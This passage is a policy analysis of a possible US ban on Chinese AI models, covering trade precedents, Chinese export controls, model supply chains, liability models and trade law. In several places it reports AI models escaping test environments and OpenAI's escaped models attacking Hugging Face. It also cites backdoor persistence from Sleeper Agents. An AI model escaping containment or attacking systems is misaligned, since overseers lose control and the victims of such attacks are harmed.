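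The cost of complying depends on what the government demands. If a quarter of Moonshot's $1 billion in annualised revenue came from the United States, which is a guess, and it kept 41 per cent of this after the cost of serving customers, as Z.ai did on its sales in 2025, losing the American market would cost it about $100 million a year. Better security and monitoring might well cost less, but delaying its next model by six months while its competitors carried on would probably cost more.

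Moonshot might also need the Chinese government's permission to agree to an inspection. China's draft export controls cover source code, training methods and saved versions of large models from the training process, and showing these to American inspectors might count as an export that requires a licence.

Whether a safer practice spreads to other countries depends on the practice. A developer can easily add filters or local data storage for customers in one country without changing its service elsewhere. Securing a laboratory for only one country is much harder, because the same guards and access controls usually protect all the models on a set of servers. A system that stops an agent from escaping during training also protects people everywhere. But a foreign government can't check these measures by testing the product, so a developer that wants American customers has the most reason to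 improve what American testers can see.

### Palm oil and solder

Economists have measured how producers respond to import restrictions in other industries. Palm oil is a useful comparison because most of the harm happens where it is produced. Indonesia and Malaysia supply 84 per cent of the world's palm oil, and growers there often clear carbon-rich peat forest to plant oil palms. Hsiao (2026), in *Coordination and Commitment in International Climate Action*, asks how well import tariffs could substitute for the regulation these two countries lack.

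Hsiao built a model of the market from satellite data on plantations and annual figures on vegetable oil prices and consumption. To estimate how buyers respond to prices, he used price changes caused by weather, which affects harvests but not what people want to eat. To estimate how growers respond, he compared the gain from investing in a plantation now with the gain from waiting. He then simulated what different policies would have done between 1988 and 2016.

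A 50 per cent production tax in the producing countries would have cut emissions by 7.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Import tariffs of similar size would have cut them by 5.4 billion tonnes, at a cost of only $15 a tonne even after compensating the producing countries. But the tariffs would have achieved this only if importers acted together and committed to keeping them. Hsiao's 2022 draft, which is somewhat more favourable to tariffs than the published version, shows how much the emissions cuts depend on both conditions.

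| Policy | Share of world consumption covered | Cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Production tax in Indonesia and Malaysia | All their output | 64% |
| Tariffs by all importers, with commitment | 80% | 56% |
| Tariffs by the EU, China and India, with commitment | 35% | 17% |
| Tariffs by the EU alone, with commitment | 12% | 2% |
| Tariffs by all importers, without commitment | 80% | 0% |

The European Union achieves little alone because of leakage. When Europeans buy less palm oil, its price falls and other countries buy more. Let e be the harm from the emissions behind a unit of palm oil, s the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1 per cent, d the percentage by which demand falls in countries without a tariff, and u the share of output those countries buy. With full commitment, Hsiao's best tariff is:

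e × s / (s + u × d)

If s and d were both 1, the tariff should be 83 per cent of the harm if all importers charged it (u = 0.2) and 53 per cent if only the EU did (u = 0.88). The EU would therefore charge a lower tariff on much less oil.

Commitment matters because a tariff can't restore forest that growers have already cleared, and it can't tax a new plantation until the trees bear fruit. In any single year, therefore, the importer pays for the tariff and gets nothing back, so it has a reason to drop it. Growers who expect this keep clearing land. When importers act together, a five-year commitment achieves 95 per cent of the effect of a permanent one, but the EU alone would need to commit for more than twenty years.

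A separate estimate of a ban's effects supports much the same conclusion. If Europe had barred palm oil linked to heavy deforestation from 2000 to 2015, deforestation would have fallen by 1.6 per cent, and about half of the oil would have gone to other markets (Dialogue Earth's *Banning high deforestation palm oil imports would barely reduce forest loss*).

Hsiao's argument about commitment carries over to AI fairly well. Just as a ban can't save a forest that has already been cleared, it can't prevent the risks a developer took in making an existing model. It can affect only the next one. But AI developers move faster than palm growers. Moonshot has released major models roughly every six months, so an importing government might need to maintain a ban for a few years instead of a few decades.

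Leakage works differently for AI, because a developer has no fixed harvest to sell elsewhere. An American ban on Kimi would not lead Indians to use it more, but Indian and Chinese customers might still bring in enough money for the next model. Investors also make AI companies harder to influence than farmers. MiniMax and Z.ai were both losing more than $10 for every $1 they earned when they went public in January 2026, and a company that can finance such losses can survive without a foreign market for a while. Finally, regulators can use satellites to check whether a grower has cleared a forest, but they have no comparable way to check whether a laboratory has improved its security.

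Electronics makers responded much more encouragingly to a European rule on hazardous substances. From July 2006 the RoHS directive barred most electrical equipment from the EU market if any uniform material in it contained more than 0.1 per cent lead, and it set limits for five other substances. Manufacturers had used tin-lead solder for decades, but many switched to lead-free solder for customers everywhere because separate production lines and stocks of parts for Europe would have cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford treats the directive as an example of what she calls the Brussels effect, in which companies adopt European rules worldwide without a treaty obliging them to. She thinks this happens when the market is large, the regulator is capable and strict, the rule applies to customers who can't move away, and dividing production between markets is expensive. Makers of military and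 aerospace electronics, which the directive exempted, went on using lead.

The EU could test a circuit board for lead without visiting the factory, and any manufacturer that met the limit could sell there. A rule that AI agents must resist planted instructions would work similarly. Developers would know what they had to achieve, and training one more resistant model might be cheaper than maintaining two versions. Under a ban on every Chinese model, a developer that made its model safer would still be shut out. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) reports a similar result for climate policy. It finds that fixed border taxes achieve only 3.4 per cent of the possible carbon reduction, while trade penalties that a club of countries lifts when outsiders comply achieve 33 to 68 per cent.

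### Beijing's export proposal and weaker hacking tools

In the autumn of 2026, several Chinese developers made their models less dangerous to foreigners after pressure from their own government. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, including 23 in AI. Six of the AI technologies would face an export ban and 17 would need a licence, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

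The bans would cover AI that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government networks. They would also cover models trained on China's most sensitive category of data. AI that helps find security flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers, would require a licence (Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026)).

The draft would require a licence for the core technology of any large model that reached two trillion parameters, used 10^26 operations in training or ranked among the world's ten best. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that by 20 October four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters, but none had reached the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. A model can qualify for the top ten on popularity, training efficiency or even safety, so a developer could in principle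 become subject to the controls by making an unusually safe model.

The draft has wide exemptions for API access, already public weights and new open-source releases. Models that a Chinese company runs on its own servers abroad might also get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final.

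Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes the controls as still only a proposal in early December, after public comments closed on 15 November. But a temporary rule took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including deals already under way.

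In mid-November Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. Tencent had cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it early that month, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model.

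The timing doesn't prove that the proposal caused these changes. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Unless officials had warned the company beforehand, it had at most about two weeks after the draft appeared to retrain and test the model, which is very little time. Z.ai's security review of GLM-5.3 took place in August, before the draft. Developers had other reasons for caution. The security company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at UK AISI. American companies were also limiting access to their best hacking models. The proposal probably reinforced a change that was already under way.

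Even so, the episode suggests that Chinese developers value foreign users. They could have kept the hacking abilities and sold the models only in China, but they weakened the models and continued to offer them abroad. However, they stood to lose the whole market outside China, which is much bigger than the United States alone. The draft also identified the abilities that Beijing considered dangerous, whereas the DeepSeek bans don't identify any dangerous abilities.

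Unlike a foreign government, Beijing can also inspect a Chinese developer's laboratory and punish its managers, and the developer can't avoid Beijing's authority by giving up one market. Its rule would also address misuse in third countries that a foreign ban misses, because criminals there can't use an ability that the published weights lack. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing attack material from the training data was a good compromise but could not eliminate the risk.

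But Beijing's aims only partly overlap with those of foreign safety regulators. Export controls do not stop a developer from building a more dangerous model for the Chinese state, and Charles Li, an analyst at the security group TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees hacking abilities as strategic assets. The improvement was also narrow, since Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of carrying out attacks but the model still did badly in Gray Swan's tests of planted instructions. Alibaba withheld Qwen's weights, which made the model harder to misuse but also harder for outsiders to test.

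### How a ban could make things worse

A developer shut out of the United States would look for customers elsewhere, and some of those customers might care less about safety. MiniMax could concentrate on Singapore and other foreign markets. A company with fewer foreign prospects might rely on Chinese state clients, as Z.ai did in its early years. Those clients have no reason to ask for American inspectors.

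A developer that lost the American market would also have less reason to meet American standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Could the EU's ban on palm oil in biofuels do more harm* (2019), a critic of the European plan made this argument about palm oil growers, who had invested in sustainability certificates partly to keep European buyers. A cloud company such as Microsoft could ask Moonshot for security improvements before agreeing to host Kimi. A complete ban would prevent that negotiation. The effect is hard to measure, and would be small for a developer that already ignored foreign standards.

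Foreign governments may also resist. Indonesia denounced the EU's deforestation rules as "regulatory imperialism" and brought a case at the World Trade Organization, while remaining committed to palm oil, according to Phenomenal World (2025). China can do considerably more. A 2021 law authorises countermeasures against foreign sanctions, and its Unreliable Entity List lets officials restrict or ban business with foreign companies that they think harm Chinese interests (Guo (2025), in *China Strengthens Export Controls And Proposes New Licensing Rules*).

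The 2020 dispute over the video app TikTok is a close precedent. The first Trump administration threatened to ban the app unless it sold its US business to an American company, and Beijing then added algorithms to its export-control list. The analyst Lian Jye Su sees the October 2026 draft as a similar response to Western rules on sovereignty over technology (Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*), although the Chinese government says the draft is not aimed at any country.

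Retaliation could extend beyond AI. China processes nearly all the world's rare earths, which Western defence and advanced manufacturers need, while the United States controls chip technology that China needs. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) argue that this mutual dependence restrains both governments, but they still expect several years of flare-ups. China could also respond by cooperating less on safety. The two governments were setting up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents when the October draft appeared, and China would lose little by slowing that work.

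Cutting trade may also weaken the restraint that comes from having something to lose. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, model a dispute between two countries whose leaders would both prefer a settlement to a war. Each leader knows privately how costly war would be to them. The one who admits to the higher cost has to make a concession, so both have a reason to understate it, and if both go too far the talks fail. The economic part of a country's cost of war is:

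log(consumption in peace) − log(consumption in war)

Trade gives both countries more to lose from a war, which makes war less likely. A country that cuts its imports becomes less dependent and has to concede less, but both sides then have weaker reasons to settle. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the best US tariff on Chinese goods would be 13 per cent if war were impossible, because the tariff lowers the prices China receives. When the risk of war is included, the best tariff falls to 8 per cent. But if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully is below 60 per cent, the best tariff rises above 13 per cent, because being less exposed to a war then matters more than preventing it.

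Méjean estimates that raising US tariffs by 20 percentage points would increase the probability of war by 2 per cent, according to VoxTalks' *The Safety Paradox*. A ban on AI models alone would have a far smaller effect, because Chinese developers' foreign sales are tiny compared with the two countries' trade in goods. The estimate is more relevant if a ban is one step in a wider separation of the two economies. It also concerns conventional war and doesn't address whether trade makes governments more careful about AI.

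### Would a ban slow a careless rival?

A supporter of a ban might accept all this and still want to slow Chinese developers down. A laboratory that earns less can buy less computing power, which gives more careful competitors extra time. This argument doesn't require the developer to comply with anything.

The direct financial effect would be small. Moonshot is valued at some $50 billion, about 50 times its annualised revenue. The $100 million a year it would lose in the earlier example is 0.2 per cent of that valuation, and investors could easily replace it. State money also covers more than 60 per cent of Chinese investment in chips and servers, according to Finance.ua. The indirect effect could be larger than the lost sales, because valuations this high depend on expected growth, and investors might expect less growth without American customers. Logan Wright of Rhodium already thinks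 that a shortage of funding will make it much harder for Chinese laboratories to expand steadily. MiniMax would probably suffer most, but American officials worry more about another developer.

Chip controls restrict computing power directly, and their effect is likely to be much larger than that of lost sales. VOA reports that Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but a person familiar with the matter said the new US rule on overseas data centres could delay it until early 2027 or later. In the worst case, if Moonshot loses all access to computing power abroad, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. These are predictions from people close to the companies, but no plausible loss of American sales would have a comparable effect on Moonshot.

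The controls also have drawbacks. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to replace Nvidia's chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks China's AI industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. The United States might then have less leverage just as Chinese models became more dangerous.

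Delay improves safety only if the developers who gain time use it well. Kimi K3 escaped from a British test environment, but OpenAI's models escaped from OpenAI's own, so it isn't obvious that slowing only Chinese developers would put more careful ones in the lead. A laboratory short of computing power may cut safety tests before it cuts training. An import ban, unlike chip controls, would also send revenue to American developers.

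## What happens when a restricted model is already inside other products?

Many American companies have built Chinese models into products that carry their own names, and a ban would force them to remove those models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each, and had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

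### Composer 2 and Airbnb's assistant

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, used it to build Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Anysphere compared possible base models on how well they predicted the company's own code, what they knew about programming and how efficiently they ran. Anysphere chose Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large collection of mostly computer code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

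Anysphere did not mention Kimi when it announced Composer 2 in March. Within hours, a developer called Fynn found an internal label beginning "kimi-k2p5" in an API response, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Anysphere's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted the omission was "a miss". Moonshot said Anysphere had an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models.

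Airbnb adapted Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support and runs them on a service provider's computers in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one model powers an assistant handling about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, while another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb had not paid Alibaba for them. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap" (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026).

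The table follows both models from the developer to the user.

| Point in the chain | Whom an American order could bind | What they know about the model's origin | Cheapest way round the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hardly anyone, since Moonshot and Alibaba train their models in China | Everything | Unnecessary, because the weights are public |
| Repository | Hugging Face | The uploader's account and whatever parent model the uploader declares | Upload the file under another name, or use a foreign site |
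| Cloud host | Fireworks, Microsoft, Airbnb's service provider | The models in their own catalogues, but not always the weights customers bring | Rent servers and load the weights privately |
| Maker of the derivative | Anysphere, Airbnb | The parent model, from their own training records | Rename the model and lie about its parent |
| Application company | Anysphere and Airbnb again, or a firm that buys a finished model | Whatever the supplier discloses | Avoid asking the supplier |
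| User | Programmers, their employers, Airbnb's guests | Very little | Carry on, since nobody can easily check |

An order to Hugging Face would be easy to enforce, but people could avoid it by keeping their own copies. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it is much harder because it needs several expensive AI chips, so a ban on hosting would stop many small firms that can't afford their own servers from using it. The ban would do less about the smaller Qwen models, some of which run on a laptop.

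The maker of the derivative is probably the best target, because it knows the parent model and has something to lose. SpaceX bought Anysphere, for example, in August for about $60 billion. Anysphere could have taken a minute to change the label that Fynn found, but lying to the government would be riskier, since its engineers know the truth and its training records show it. Although no law required it, Anysphere told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

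Pressure works less well on thousands of small companies that no committee has heard of, or on a foreign company that builds a derivative and sells access to Americans. The disclosure plan that officials discussed in November would have the same weakness.

### Copies already downloaded

A government can order companies to delete a model, but it can confirm this only by inspecting their computers. In their report on the three companies, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare the problem with removing Huawei's telecommunications equipment, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme. They think AI models will be harder to find than radios on cell towers, because companies can adapt and rename the models. Replacing a model may still be quicker than replacing a telephone network. DoorDash's longest estimate was six months, for a model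 embedded in a larger system.

The government could instead allow existing copies and restrict only new releases, much as it did with foreign-made drones in December 2025. Companies would not have to replace their models suddenly, and the old models would gradually become obsolete. But this could keep people on less secure versions. For example, a rule that allowed only DeepSeek's easily hijacked 2025 models would have excluded the more resistant GLM-5.2.

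Neither approach would do anything about criminals who use these models. The House committees say an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks in late September and early October.

### How to identify a model's parent

The simplest test uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. DoorDash uses hashes to check that it downloaded the model files it meant to. A hash can identify an exact copy with near certainty, but changing a single weight changes the code, so it can't identify a derivative.

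An inspector can also look at a model's design, such as the number of layers and how it divides text into tokens. A derivative usually keeps these features because changing them is expensive. However, developers also copy one another's published designs, so a match justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that one model came from the other.

Comparing the weights themselves gives much stronger evidence. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with largely unrelated weights. Further training usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative's weights stay strongly correlated with its parent's. A company could hide the correlation by reordering the model's internal units, which can be done without changing its answers, but an inspector can often match the units up again. Heavy retraining, or merging several models into one, makes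 the result less certain.

This comparison requires the derivative's weights, which companies like Anysphere keep private. Outsiders without the weights can only ask both models the same unusual questions and look for similar odd answers. Such similarities are weaker evidence, because a model distilled from Kimi could answer like Kimi without containing any of its weights. Asking a model to name its developer provides even weaker evidence, because it may repeat a name from its training data.

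A test that is right most of the time would still wrongly flag many products. Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI products are derived from a Chinese model, and a behavioural test detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 180 products correctly and 40 wrongly, so 18 per cent of the flagged products would not be derived from a Chinese model. A regulator could reasonably use such a test to choose whose weights to examine, but it would need better evidence before imposing a penalty.

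### How much foreign content makes a product foreign?

People may agree on a product's parent model but disagree about whether the product is foreign. Composer 2, for example, is mostly American if judged by the computing power used to train it. Lee Robinson, an Anysphere vice president, said that Kimi accounted for about a quarter of that computing power and Anysphere's own training for the rest.

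A rule based on computing power would be easy to write. If the foreign developer used C and the domestic company added D, the foreign share is:

C / (C + D)

Anysphere's D was about three times C. To cut the foreign share to 10 per cent, it would have needed a D of nine times C, or three times as much training as it did. Such a rule would encourage companies to train models longer than necessary just to reduce the foreign share. The share is also a poor measure of safety. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, further safety training did not reliably remove a planted trigger, so a hidden flaw might survive intact in a model that was only a quarter Chinese.

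Banning any contact with a Chinese model would be too broad. Anysphere also experimented on a small Qwen model to see whether more training on code would improve later reinforcement learning. That experiment put no Qwen weights into Composer 2, but a ban on products developed using Qwen, worded like the DeepSeek order's third-party clause, might arguably cover it. A rule based only on the seller's address would be too narrow, because it would treat K2 Think, an Emirati model that started from Qwen, as unrelated to China.

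It makes more sense to choose the test according to the danger. If the government is worried about data, it should ask who operates the servers and can read the prompts. Airbnb's system does well on that test, as the House committees largely accept. If the government is worried about a hidden flaw, it should check for any weights inherited from the restricted model. If it is worried about dependence, it should ask how long a company could manage without the developer's next release.

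### Who pays for accidents?

A rule aimed at one company in the supply chain can change how much the others spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one AI provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The agencies, not the provider, bear the fines and reputational damage from such accidents.

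The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm separately over a fee. The firms add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Each firm's cost of producing one unit, before the fee, is:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, while b reflects how expensive accidents are and β reflects how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

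A firm adds data until the next example costs as much as it saves. If λ is the price of an example and A is the profit a firm loses when its unit cost rises by one, the firm wants a total safety level of:

K = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Suppose K is 100 and ρ is one half. If the provider uses 2,500 examples, they count as 50, and each firm adds another 50. If it cuts back to 900, they count as 30, and each firm adds 70. The finished product is equally safe either way. The total rises above 100 only if the provider uses more than 10,000 examples, in which case the firms add nothing.

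The provider invests in safety because a safer model is worth more to the firms, which lets it charge higher fees, but it receives only part of the extra value. The firms would gain collectively by paying for more upstream safety, yet each negotiates only its own fee. With ρ at one half, subscription fees and equal bargaining power, the provider uses a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry. While the firms are still filling the gap, this underinvestment doesn't make the product less safe, but it wastes money because several firms repeat work the provider could have done once. Where the provider would ideally go beyond K, underinvestment can also reduce safety.

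Competing firms each want lower accident costs than their rivals, so together they spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

Tsoy then considers minimum safety standards. A standard for the finished product changes nothing if it is below K. If it is higher, total safety rises and the provider contributes at least as much to safety as before. A standard for the provider's model also never reduces total safety, even though firms may contribute less. Very strict standards can make firms give up using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

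In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider would not change safety, because the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost. Alibaba could not pass the cost on to Airbnb this way, because Airbnb pays it no fee. An American court might also struggle to collect damages from a developer in China.

### Why a weak rule might reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a rule for finished products can do harm. They consider one general-purpose developer and one specialist company that adapts its model. The developer brings safety up to a level g, and the specialist raises it to a final level s. In the simplest version, revenue equals s, and the cost of each company's contribution is the square of that contribution. If they share the revenue equally, their profits are:

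developer: s/2 − g²

specialist: s/2 − (s − g)²

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each contribute 0.25, final safety is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the companies were already achieving. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must still reach 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to 0.0049, barely enough to keep it in business. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

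With these numbers, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by up to a quarter. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in which Laufer explains the work, compares this to making restaurants inspect all their ingredients while leaving suppliers unregulated, so that the suppliers may relax their own checks.

A stronger rule raises safety even if it applies only to the specialist, but it can leave that company with no profit. This happens with a requirement of 0.8, where the developer does just enough to keep the specialist in the market. Rules for both companies work better. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. The companies would not meet these levels without the rules, because once the developer has invested, the specialist earns more by doing less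 than it promised.

The two models give different results because the downstream companies respond differently when a supplier does less safety work. Tsoy's firms aim for a fixed total level of safety and already make up for whatever the provider leaves out, so a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back. The specialist in Laufer's model adds a fixed amount of safety regardless of what the developer has done. If the developer cuts back, the product becomes less safe and the developer loses revenue. A weak rule protects the developer from that loss by forcing the specialist to fill the gap.

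This difference comes from assumptions about costs. For Tsoy's firms, each extra safety example costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last, while for Laufer's specialist, each extra unit of safety earns the same but costs more than the last. Tsoy's provider also negotiates its fees after investing, so a safer model can earn a higher fee, whereas Laufer's companies agree on their shares beforehand. A bank with a fixed tolerance for errors is probably more like Tsoy's firms, and a start-up that adds the same standard filters to any model is probably more like Laufer's specialist. Both analyses are theoretical, and neither measures how real companies respond.

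### What the two models leave out

In both models, the regulator can set a standard for the upstream developer, which the US government can't do directly for Moonshot or Alibaba. It can regulate Airbnb, but Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing, so Alibaba has little financial reason to react. The backfiring effect is more likely with a paid American supplier, which Airbnb might switch to after a ban.

Tsoy briefly considers open-weight models. If firms only threaten to use one when negotiating with a provider, the provider's fees fall and safety doesn't change. If they adopt one, safety is generally lower, because they lose the provider's extra safety training. A ban could then improve safety by moving firms to a more careful provider. But this assumes that the open-weight developer has done no extra safety work, which is doubtful for GLM-5.2.

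In both models, safety is also something that companies can see and choose. Neither includes a flaw that nobody has found, a false declaration about an AI model's parent, or weights stolen from a laboratory. Tsoy assumes the regulator can enforce its standards perfectly.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The incentives that work for ordinary accidents would be too weak to prevent catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A start-up worth $10 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 billion accident than a $10 million one. Its customers and everyone else would bear the remaining loss, so even a market that handles bad legal advice well could do too little to prevent a disaster.

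### Prices, suppliers and hosts

According to the House report summarised in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. The report gives no comparison for companies that run models on their own computers. Uren also cites the report's figure that 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

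A closed model may cost several times as much as an open one and still be a small expense. If each of Airbnb's 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries uses 3,000 tokens, which is a guess, then at mid-2025 average prices the bill would be about $83,000 a year for an open model (23 cents per million tokens) and $670,000 for a closed one ($1.86 per million). Even at 30 times the open price, the bill would be $2.5 million, while Airbnb's revenue exceeds $10 billion. Airbnb may care more about being able to modify the model. It told investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

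Anysphere is in a different position because running AI models is its business. It presents Composer 2 as cheaper to run than rival models are to buy. A ban would make it repeat its own training on another base model, which smaller coding companies would find harder to afford. Higher running costs could also reduce safety spending. In Tsoy's model, firms with higher unavoidable costs sell less, so they save less by preventing accidents. If such costs reduced A by a quarter and β were 1, the firm's preferred safety level would fall by 13 per cent.

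A ban would also leave companies with fewer suppliers, some of which compete with their own customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI and also offers its own application. The provider can win customers for its application by giving rival applications slower or less capable service, but it loses the rivals' fees if they leave.

Suppose a provider could gain $10 million in sales by degrading the service it sells to rivals, who pay it $50 million in fees. If the rivals have no other supplier, the provider gains the $10 million. If it would lose a quarter of the fees, it ends up $2.5 million worse off and has no reason to degrade the service. Besanson sees an elevated risk in coding tools, where Anthropic's Claude Code competes with products that depend on Anthropic's models, but the calibration is illustrative and doesn't show that Anthropic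 has degraded its service to rivals. Composer 2 gave Anysphere a partial alternative to such suppliers. Anysphere's new owner, SpaceX, also has the Grok models, but an independent rival wouldn't have that backup.

Rules on cloud companies could also send users to worse hosts. Microsoft offers Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, and its catalogue page, *FW Kimi K2.5*, warns customers that the two companies share data and leaves them to decide whether this meets their compliance requirements. This doesn't guarantee safety, but both companies are American, so a regulator can question them and a customer can sue them. If they had to remove Kimi, some customers would run it on their own servers, which would keep their data private but end any outside monitoring for misuse. Others might use a host in China, which would send their prompts to the country the ban was meant to keep them from.

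The House committees want a national open-weight programme to make it easier to switch from restricted models. The programme would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. If it produced a competitive model, a later ban would disrupt users much less, though many might have switched before any ban.

### The danger of a shared flaw

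When many products are built on the same model, one hidden flaw can affect them all at once. Suppose 100 companies each use an AI model, and each model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. On average one company will be affected, whether they all use the same model or 100 unrelated ones. But if they share a model, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 will be affected together, while with unrelated models that chance is practically zero.

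A ban on the most popular Chinese model would remove that model's flaws from products, but it might concentrate users on another model. Suppose 40 per cent of products are built on Qwen, and 30, 20 and 10 per cent are built on three other models. The chance that two randomly chosen products are built on the same model is the sum of the squared shares, or 30 per cent. If Qwen disappears and its users divide among the other models in proportion to their size, the chance rises to 39 per cent.

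Whether this makes the country safer depends on how much more likely Qwen is than the other models to contain a serious flaw. If the damage grows with the square of the number of products affected, and each of the other models has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the ban reduces the expected damage only if Qwen's chance is above about 1.6 per cent. Someone who suspects a deliberate backdoor could easily put the chance above that, while someone who thinks all large models have similar undiscovered bugs would expect the ban to increase the damage.

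Uren calls the committees' evidence of extra risk "a bit handwavy", because ordinary tests can miss problems in any AI system. He finds it reassuring that DoorDash treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and uses several overlapping safeguards. These precautions limit the damage a hidden flaw can do, whichever country the model comes from, but they can't reliably catch a subtle error in a large amount of code.

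### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face needed to reconstruct what an attacker had done inside its systems from more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried American frontier models through their commercial APIs, but the analysis involved sending them the attacker's real commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that the models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

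Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026) reports that AI agents did an analysis in hours that would normally take days, and that no stolen passwords or attack data left the company's systems. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's escaped models. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable, vetted model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack.

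The case is a good argument for having an open-weight model available, but a weaker one for needing a Chinese model. Exame notes that control mattered, not superior performance, so an American open-weight model might have worked if it was capable enough. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in the argument for open-weight models, since its business depends on people sharing models.

OpenAI responded by bringing Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, also favours controlled access over removing safeguards. Controlled access could meet much of defenders' need without giving every criminal the same tool. But Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London warns that defenders are at a disadvantage when safeguards restrict them and attackers can still get capable models.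 GLM-5.2 is already public, so an American ban would restrict law-abiding security teams more than attackers.

Trusted access also has to be in place before an emergency, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the intrusion. A small hospital or town council may never have applied. Even an approved company would have to send sensitive evidence to its supplier, which would be awkward if the supplier's own models had carried out the attack. A government that banned Chinese models could reduce this problem by exempting defensive work on isolated computers. Companies would need to be able to get the exemption in advance, since an investigator can't wait weeks for a licence while an intruder is still in the network.

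## What does international trade law allow?

A government that bans foreign AI models may break promises it has made through the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members include the United States and China. The bans on DeepSeek in government offices raise few problems, because the WTO's main rules against discrimination don't cover what a government buys for its own use. A ban on private use is much harder to defend, though the difficulty depends partly on whether a model is a good or a service, which WTO members have never settled.

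### Good, service or neither?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. World Trade Organization (WTO) members have argued since 1998 about which agreement applies to software delivered over the internet. The WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) notes that the question is still open and could matter for AI, since models are software, but that members had not discussed it in that context.

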